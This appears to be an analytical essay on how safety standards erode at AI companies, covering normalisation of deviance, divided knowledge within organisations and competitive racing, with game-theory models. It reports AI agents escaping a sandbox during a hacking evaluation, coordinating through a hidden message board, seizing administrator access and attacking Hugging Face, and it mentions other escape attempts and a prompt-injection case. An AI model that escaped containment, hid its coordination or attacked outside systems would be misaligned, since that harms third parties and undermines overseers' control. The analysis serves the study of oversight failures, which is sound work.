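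Past success is even less informative when someone may be attacking the system. One form of attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI system reads, such as a web page, to make the system act against its user's wishes. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay in which Johann Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let AI systems act on untrusted text, and relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time." Unlike a faulty O-ring, an attacker may wait for a valuable target, so two years without a successful attack could mean that the defences are good or that nobody competent has yet had a reason to try. Rehberger's essay is an argument about the industry, however, and doesn't count how many companies have relaxed oversight.

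Near misses are better evidence than a record of disasters avoided, provided people treat them as warnings. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sealed test environment in 1.5 per cent of test runs. That figure is far more informative than the absence of a catastrophe, but escape attempts at that rate, launch after launch, could also become routine in Vaughan's sense. Publishing the figure is a good sign, though we can't tell from this whether Anthropic's staff still find it alarming.

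### The case that AI companies are drifting

Barkett and colleagues make the fullest argument that normalisation is a danger at AI companies. It has four premises:

1. Pressure to produce, false assurance from success, structural secrecy and weakening oversight came before the Challenger disaster, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.
2. The same four conditions exist in AI development.
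3. They are more acute there, because the companies are young, their systems are harder to inspect and the industry has no mature safety standard to measure itself against.
4. They work through safety procedures, so an organisation can complete every procedure and still drift towards failure.

They conclude that AI companies are structurally predisposed to drift, even if nobody there is negligent or malicious.

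The Boeing case supports the first and last premises well. The software that caused the crashes began as a minor system for rare situations. During development Boeing gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator.

The first premise has a weakness, though, because all three organisations had a disaster. Plenty of organisations have deadlines, hierarchies and friendly regulators, and we would need to know how many of them never had a disaster. To show that the pattern is widespread, Barkett and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues, which covered 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail and found evidence of these dynamics in every sector. The review makes it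 unlikely that NASA was unusual, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and researchers who set out to apply the concept of normalisation are more likely than others to find it.

The second premise needs evidence from inside AI companies, and there isn't much. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted there just as it did at NASA. OpenAI's safety reviews put the burden on the people who want to launch, at least on paper, but this is weak evidence against the claim because NASA also had a formal and adversarial review before every flight and repeatedly approved the flawed seals. The executives who answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release date seem to fit the claim, but OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't.

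Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and revised policies could equally come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. The full record of a drift becomes available only after the failure. They also accept that people in AI are much more aware of such risks than people at NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage. AI companies employ large safety teams, and several publish warnings about their own technology. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough while the organisational structures remain the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

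Testimony from former employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, some of whom describe standards eroding after uneventful releases, could help to date a change in standards. But people who rejected the change can't show how many of their colleagues came to accept it.

### Do the rules follow risks or rivals?

Barkett and colleagues also propose a test that outsiders can apply. They look at whether changes to a company's safety framework follow new information about safety, which would suggest the company is learning, or follow competitive events, which would suggest it is normalising deviance. If it is normalising deviance, the rules should also become more permissive over time and make more allowance for what rivals do.

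Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause if a model reached a given capability before a specified safeguard was in place. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the commitment to pause. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as explaining that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

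Kaplan's reason is about rivals, so it counts as normalisation on this test. Karnofsky's is closer to learning. A rule that gives evaluators a strong motive to find nothing is defective, and a company that notices this should change something. But Anthropic had learned about the rule's side effects, which did not show that the models were safer than it had thought. It could also have tried to fix the defect by keeping the commitment and having someone with less to lose make the judgement.

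OpenAI's record contains evidence both for and against normalisation. Its framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Barkett and colleagues would expect this kind of provision under normalisation, although the conditions limit it. But the rewrite that OpenAI had begun by August 2026 came after the company had new safety information, because its models had broken into Hugging Face.

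A company can also change its standard in practice without rewriting it. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cyberattack capability. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. NASA had a similar problem in 1980, when it classed the joint as having a backup in its list of critical parts but noted in the accompanying text that nobody could verify the backup.

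A company can depart from a rule without its standards having drifted. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on one test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding. A week is too short for a standard to erode through uneventful releases, so it seems more likely that the rule never had much force.

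More basically, the test can't separate normalisation from competition. Kaplan said that Anthropic couldn't pause alone, not that experience had taught it that pausing was unnecessary. Someone can hold that view and still think the old rule was right, in which case their standards haven't shifted. The dates of revisions can show what a company was responding to, but not whether its staff have come to prefer the weaker rule.

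Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stronger rules, and all her examples are failures. A fair application of the test would count every revision at each company, including those that made the rules stricter.

### Release, observe, repair

OpenAI has a principled reason for releasing models before finding every fault. The Indian Express describes OpenAI's approach, "iterative deployment", as releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge.

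The case for releasing a model to learn about its faults is that laboratory tests miss some of them. OpenAI learned how sycophantic its GPT-4o update was only after releasing it. If it had spent another month running the same tests in the laboratory, it might have learned nothing new. Delay also lets an undiscovered fault survive into a later model, where it could do more harm.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, attacked iterative deployment in his resignation essay, published in the Atlantic in October 2026. Asianet Newsable quotes his view that it "guarantees periodic failures". The arithmetic supports him. If each launch carries a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 12 launches is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 per cent, and over 50 launches it is 92 per cent. A defender of iterative deployment could accept this and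 reply that periodic failures are necessary for learning. So the disagreement is mainly about how much harm a failure does. Robinson thinks that the harm is growing with the technology's capabilities, and he wants "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

OpenAI replied that it doesn't let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

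The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for defenders of iterative deployment. OpenAI could withdraw a sycophantic model after release, but its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so holding back the release would not have prevented the harm.

Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He told readers that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, as one would expect from Vaughan's account. But nuclear power and aviation are less reassuring models than they seem. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that both industries learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people. The Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes also happened decades after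 these industries had adopted many of the precautions he admires. Robinson says that AI companies also need new science before they build significantly more capable systems.

NASA also repaired problems as it found them. It flew the shuttle, found damage, adjusted the putty and flew again, but it had no fixed point at which continued damage would stop the flights until someone had redesigned the joint. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies release models in stages, with each new stage requiring positive evidence of safety, and that the people who can halt a release be independent of those who want to ship it. A company could follow this advice and still learn from its users, but some of its releases would be late.

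## Divided responsibility and information that does not reach decision-makers

Barkett and colleagues want the people who can halt a release to be independent of those who want to ship it. That helps only if the people who can halt it hear about safety problems. In a large company, one employee may notice something wrong, another may understand why it matters, and a third may have the authority to stop it. If they don't share what they know, an unsafe practice can continue even though nobody decided that it should.

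The theory comes from studies of governments, schools and NASA. The evidence from technology companies is mainly one interview study and OpenAI's own account of how its models came to attack Hugging Face.

### How a practice continues without a decision

Vaughan calls the loss of safety information between departments structural secrecy. It doesn't require anyone to be secretive, though the name can suggest deliberate concealment. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book on a US government website, mentions a tendency towards secrecy within NASA's separate groups. But Psych Safety points out that Thiokol's engineers did raise their concerns, and the relevant information still never came together in one place.

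Vaughan found that NASA consistently followed its own procedures, according to Columbia Magazine. But each level of a hierarchy has to summarise what it heard from the level below, so doubts can be lost even if everyone summarises honestly.

Some arithmetic shows how much can go missing. Suppose that one test in 100 at Ana's company is going seriously wrong. Three employees each come across a different clue about the same test, and each clue is ten times as likely to turn up if the test is going wrong as if it isn't. An employee with one clue should put the odds of serious trouble at 10 to 99, which is a 9 per cent chance. Someone with all three clues should put them at 1,000 to 99, or 91 per cent. If staff stop a test only when they think serious trouble is more likely than not, none of the three will stop this one, and none of them has made a mistake. (The clues have to be independent.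 Three people who noticed the same thing would have only one clue between them.)

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson still argued for judging each official by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault, rather than blaming the organisation as a whole or only the person at the top.

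Suppose that in the team of ten, Ana and two colleagues each run a test that catches a certain fault nine times out of ten. If the tests fail independently, all three miss the fault only once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Ana is short of time and drops her test, since the other two together would still miss the fault only once in 100. Her colleagues reason the same way and drop theirs, each unaware that the others have done so. The team now has no test for the fault, which none of the three would have agreed to.

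This stretches the definition of persistence without endorsement, because people can't privately reject something they don't know about. At most, we can say that Ana and her colleagues would reject the result if somebody showed it to them.

Sometimes the company has a good policy that doesn't affect the work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate to outsiders while daily work carries on separately, a pattern called decoupling. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a policy to improve teaching but isn't in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

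Ali and colleagues also describe a subtler problem than ignored policies, in which staff follow a policy but it does little to achieve its purpose. A company might require four weeks of safety tests, and its evaluators might complete them, but the launch date stays the same whatever they find. An auditor who checked the paperwork would catch a team that tested for only one week, but would not notice that the results had no effect on the launch. They cite earlier work predicting that this problem is more common today, because outsiders who demand transparency tend to treat an ignored policy as a moral failure, and that it is also more common where results are hard to measure, as they are in safety.

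### Responsible-AI staff without authority

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people to learn whether technology companies' promises about ethical AI affected their products. Of these, 21 worked or had worked on responsible AI, which aims to stop AI products from treating people unfairly or otherwise harming them. The other four worked in machine learning. The interviewees' companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands.

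Few of the responsible-AI staff met open hostility. They described most product teams as agreeable, and some were surprised by how warmly colleagues received them. But they generally couldn't require anyone to change a product. Leaders set launch dates, and product managers controlled the time and money for meeting them, so an ethics worker who wanted to replace a faulty dataset had to persuade a product manager to pay for it. One former employee said "No one was antagonistic to it" and blamed the difficulty on pressure to launch.

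Teams also tended to ask for advice late, often after they had trained a model and were about to release it. By then even a sympathetic manager had a strong reason to refuse major changes.

Companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and expected ethics staff to produce numbers too. One intern had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw evidence that concrete while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising, so he couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. A warning that reaches the right manager can still be lost when that manager moves to another team.

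One interviewee, a director who did not work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, including in his own part of the business. He may have been defending his employer, but he may also have assumed there were no problems because none were reported. Ali and colleagues then contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

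Six replies are far too few to estimate how common such ignorance is. For the main sample, Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, and those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated. The interviewees were also giving their impressions of what product teams thought, and may have mistaken politeness for support, particularly as some teams acknowledged a criticism and then said they would not act on it.

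The study provides direct evidence from technology companies, but it does not cover tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a formal place in launch decisions, which most of the interviewees lacked. A few interviewees worked at companies that required reviews early in a product's development, and they mostly liked the reviews. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) notes that such a review could still become a box-ticking exercise, which would be another case of decoupling.

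### The Hugging Face incident as a sequence of decisions

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the attack on Hugging Face gives dates for what several groups of employees noticed and did before anyone understood what was happening.

The attack began in ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. Staff ran it in a sandbox that was meant to have no internet access, with some safeguards switched off to measure the model's full ability. The agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, all had access to one internal service for downloading approved software. They learned to leave messages for one another there and used flaws in the service to escape the sandbox.

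By 26 May, agents in training runs had reached the internet, although their environment did not allow it. Around that time, an internal team saw some of this access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom it told, or whether it had the power to stop a training run. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew about the internet access in late May. The company knew only in the sense that some employees did, and the people who needed this information in July don't seem to have had it.

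On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff, who could advise on whether to stop the run, said that stopping it was not required. OpenAI doesn't say who had the authority to decide. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before the alert, but responders apparently did not discover this until the following week.

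Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage. The next day, responders investigating the outage found the administrator-level compromise. They had the authority to take the service offline, and did so. Over two days, staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report.

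The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's explanation is that the existence of the message board, and the significance of the agents' communication, were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June. Fixing the flaw and carrying on would have seemed sensible to leaders who thought that agents had broken in through a particular flaw. If they had known that agents were teaching one another how to break in, they would have had reason to expect knowledge of the next flaw to spread just as quickly. They might also have asked whether a model trained while the board existed had learned to look for such boards.

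On 8 July agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and identified about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack while it was going on, so nobody could decide how to respond. The company had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Even if that is right, staff would still have had to act on the alert, and those who investigated the June alert let the evaluation continue.

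Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At the time, OpenAI's own systems held evidence that its agents had carried out the attack.

On 19 July, an alert about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure finally led to the answer. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies compared their findings and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

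Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, suggests that OpenAI might never have noticed the attack if the agents had targeted only Hugging Face. That seems too pessimistic, because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and would probably have asked OpenAI about it.

### Which explanation fits?

The incident meets part of the definition of a shortcut. OpenAI's rules required these agents to stay off the internet. On three occasions (late May, 27 June and 7 July), work continued after someone had seen signs that the agents were getting around their restrictions, though the reason it continued is less clear.

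Of the possible explanations, OpenAI's account most directly supports divided knowledge. This explains the decision to resume on 7 July well, but it explains much less well why the on-call staff advised against stopping on 27 June. The responders that day knew about both the message board and the movement through the network. They may have lacked other clues, such as the observation from May, but they already knew more about how the agents were communicating than the leaders did on 7 July.

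A lowered standard could explain their advice. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI expected its models to keep trying to get past their restrictions, and so paid little attention to attempts or even occasional successes. An anonymous employee's remark to TIME, quoted in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, gives this some support: "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them." That resembles NASA's approach to its O-rings. But normalisation of deviance requires standards to loosen over time, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI's responders would once have stopped an evaluation over this behaviour, so they may never have had a stricter standard.

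The main evidence for deadline pressure is the emails in which executives reportedly answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, attributes the whole affair to greed. Pressure to release on time could well explain why OpenAI ran these evaluations without monitoring the agents' reasoning. It explains what the on-call staff did on 27 June less well, because no public evidence shows that they knew of the emails or had a deadline in mind. The quick restart on 7 July could reflect deadline pressure or leaders' belief that they had fixed the problem.

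The staff may simply have made an error that competent people could make. Agents are supposed to hack during a hacking test such as ExploitGym, so an alert about agents scanning a network is weaker evidence of trouble then than at other times. Reuters' sources, cited by The Decoder, said that OpenAI often ran many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. To judge the advice on 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The advice would look like a reasonable decision that went wrong if there had been hundreds, but careless if there had been only two.

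This defence weakens as the evidence accumulates. By 5 July, responders had found that agents had taken over a shared service, which is hard to dismiss as normal behaviour for a test. The most plausible explanation is therefore misjudgement or excessive tolerance in June, and missing information in July. Deadline pressure may have contributed to both.

### Hindsight and the critics' questions

OpenAI seems unsure how much to blame itself. It wrote in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". "Could" leaves open the possibility that everyone acted reasonably on what they knew. OpenAI also conceded in the blog post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

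Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. The leaders who restarted the evaluations appear to have missed the message board, while the responders in June found it but did not stop the run. Better reporting lines would help prevent missed warnings, but getting staff to act on warnings they have seen requires better judgement about what a warning means, or a rule that does not rely on the on-call staff's judgement. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was not clear enough before.

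Marley Smith of the World Ethical Data Foundation, a nonprofit, asked whether OpenAI had left its models unattended or had known what they were doing and been unable to contain them. During the days of the attack, the situation appears to have been closer to OpenAI leaving them unattended. Neither description fully fits the earlier weeks, when some employees saw part of what the agents were doing and OpenAI contained part of it.

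Mowshowitz asks how anyone could see agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet and not treat it as an emergency. He also wonders why leaders did not ask, after the outage, how so many agents had learned the same way in. Asking this could have led them to the message board without help from the team in May or the responders in June. Structural secrecy explains why information doesn't reach decision-makers on its own, but people in charge of an investigation can also look for it.

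### What the people involved privately thought

We don't know whether the people in this sequence approved of letting the work continue. Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's account to mean that the team in May decided not to report what it saw to its superiors. OpenAI states only that the team saw the activity and that certain leaders did not know about the board in July. Based on the public record, the team could have been alarmed and told a manager who did nothing, assumed that the security staff already knew, or not thought the matter important.

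The same is true of the on-call staff. They may have sincerely thought the run was safe enough, or they may have wanted to stop it but expected a hostile reaction. Each person may also have had doubts but mistaken the others' calm for confidence, which would be pluralistic ignorance. One line about their advice is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and OpenAI does not say how many people were involved or whether they disagreed.

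The outside investigation doesn't fill the gap, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, after most of the important decisions. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. As a result, the public knows a good deal about why agents joined the attack, and that some declined, but almost nothing about why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue.

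More may come out, as OpenAI says it is still reviewing the processes that shaped its response. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and 15 states had earlier told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Messages that responders sent each other on 27 June would be better evidence than their memories of that day, because what they have learned since will have affected those memories. But someone who privately doubted the advice may not have put those doubts in writing.

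## Competition and deadlines that make stopping costly

Even if everyone at an AI company knows that their colleagues also think one week of testing is too short, the company may still launch, because it would lose customers to a rival if it delayed and the rival didn't. Better reporting lines or a secret ballot wouldn't change this.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, describes the result of competition as a collective action problem. When one company cuts its safety tests to launch sooner, others feel pressure to match it. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, while their competitive positions hardly change.

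The theory in this section comes from economics, and the laboratory evidence comes from a single experiment. AI companies also provide some direct evidence. Their chief executives argued publicly in 2026 about whether to slow down, and several companies delayed models on their own.

### Two games with different remedies

Two companies must each decide whether to test a model fully or cut testing short. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to company A and the second is its value to company B.

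In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by cutting alone:

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts testing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In an assurance game, each company does best if both test:

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A cuts testing | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In both games, the companies would rather both test than both cut. The games differ in what a company wants to do once it is sure its rival will test.

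Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B testing fully. In the assurance game, A can expect 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* points from testing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from cutting, so testing is at least as good if *p* is 50 per cent or more. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can expect 1 + 2*p* from testing and 2 + 2*p* from cutting. Cutting yields one more point whatever *p* is, so A would still cut even if it knew B would test.

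The remedy therefore depends on the game. Companies in an assurance game need good reason to believe one another, which an outsider could provide by checking that both are testing. Reassurance doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, so somebody has to change the payoffs. In this example, a penalty of more than one point for cutting would be enough.

The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will test. Suppose company A has four rivals, any one of which could spoil the result by cutting testing, and A will test only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that all four will too. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to test, A must be about 84 per cent sure of each.

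Companies also launch more than one model, which can give them a reason to keep testing despite the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company tests fully until it catches the other cutting tests, then cuts its own from then on. If *q* is the probability that the contest continues after each launch, a company that always tests expects 3/(1 − *q*) points, and one that starts cutting now expects 4 + 2*q*/(1 − *q*). Always testing is at least as good if *q* is 0.5 or more. Secrecy about testing makes restraint harder to sustain, because if a company can cut tests twice before its rival finds out, *q* has to be at least 0.71.

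### Managers and launch dates

A similar conflict can arise inside a company. Suppose the manager of Ana's team gets a $50,000 bonus for launching on time. Cutting the tests adds a 2 per cent chance of a serious fault, which would cost him $1 million in lost pay and prospects and the company $100 million. His expected loss is $20,000, less than his bonus, so he launches. The company's expected loss is $2 million. If waiting three weeks would cost it only $1 million, the launch is bad for the company and also goes against the team's conscience.

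The manager may agree with Ana about the tests. He may also expect that if he refuses, the company will give the launch to someone who won't.

Equity can have the same effect on ordinary staff. An employee who is two months from receiving her first shares, as Jacob Coxon was, and merely dislikes next month's test plan has a strong reason to stay quiet until she has the shares.

Little is public about how AI companies tie managers' pay to launch dates. The closest evidence is what Ali and colleagues heard about launch pressure at technology companies, and the OpenAI executives' reported reply to the warning about monitoring. However large this problem is, a company can fix it without its rivals' consent because it sets its own bonuses.

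### The race to build the first AI

The best-known model of competition between AI developers is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, under these assumptions:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
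2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs a better chance of winning against a worse chance of surviving the win. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival. The cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, *n* being the number of teams. These balance at

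*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. All the teams would be better off if all of them were completely safe, since each would win just as often, but no team gains by being safe alone.

The surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
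|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Only their own | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Everyone's | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to drop precautions until the rival would gain nothing by taking even fewer. Halving the enmity between teams cuts the risk from 60 per cent to 20 per cent when there are five teams and none knows anything about capabilities, including its own.

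Adding teams usually increases the danger, though not always when each team knows only its own capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a more recent model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more companies also shifts its resources towards speed.

Critics have questioned the trade-off at the centre of the race model. One commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that teams need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. An AI agent that ignores instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. This argument weakens the model for faults that customers notice, but not for those that appear only in rare or extreme conditions.

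A more serious limitation is that each team chooses once. Real companies watch one another and can change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety, both companies run a risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. What they do depends on the size of that risk:

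- If the risk is low, they race, and both earn more than they would by keeping pace with safety research.
- If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable. Each company races against a rival that always races, but can afford to slow down if the rival will respond in kind.
- If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains from slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

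The middle case resembles the assurance game. In one example, a leader that slows down briefly against a determined racer earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it kept racing. That small loss is enough to keep both companies racing, though both would prefer to slow down.

When the risk is low, the companies in the model would race even if they could sign a binding agreement not to, so their executives can't blame competition for the race. The public might still want them to slow down, because the companies count only their own lost profits, not everyone else's losses.

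Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, learning that a rival is close can only lead a company to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up. If companies can hide their progress for long enough, pacing breaks down in the moderate case. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who can reveal a company's internal progress before a launch. Their result seems more relevant to companies that release models every few months, but it covers only two companies, both of which seek only profit.

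### An experiment with a racing game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. Pairs of participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development for at least five rounds. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

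The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60 and 90 per cent. Further analysis of 338 participants showed that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

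Someone who reacts to a rival's last move might well test fully if the rival did, as in an assurance game. But people also reciprocate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two games. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. Also, setbacks in their game hurt only one player, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everybody.

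### What the chief executives said

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". He proposed that companies admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He thought some agreements on pace would be legally difficult and need government support.

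Anthropic was willing to accept outside scrutiny whatever its rivals did, but wanted them to join it in any limits on speed. This suggests that Amodei thinks slowing down alone would harm the company more than scrutiny would.

Sam Altman agreed with Dario Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and later praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits, as Mills reports. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

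These statements are weaker evidence than they seem of which game the companies are in. In both tables, a company gains when its rival tests, whether or not it tests too, so an executive who planned to cut would have the same reason to call for restraint as one who planned to test. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't explain why Altman, whose company Karpf thought was losing, agreed.

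Mark Zuckerberg's dissent is more informative because he denied that there was a dilemma. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him saying every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months, and he said "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026) reports that he expected trust and alignment to become selling points and noted that companies are liable for harm.

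If Zuckerberg is right, a company benefits from testing fully whatever its rivals do. This is plausible for faults that annoy customers or lead to lawsuits, but less plausible for a disaster whose costs exceed anything a company could pay. The incentives he describes also didn't prevent Muse from breaking into another company's systems during a security test, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration.

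It would be better to ask all of them whether they would test fully if they were certain that their rivals would. An honest yes would suggest an assurance game, and an honest no would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks Amodei a related question: whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because of AI's benefits. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone took part.

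### Delays that companies made alone

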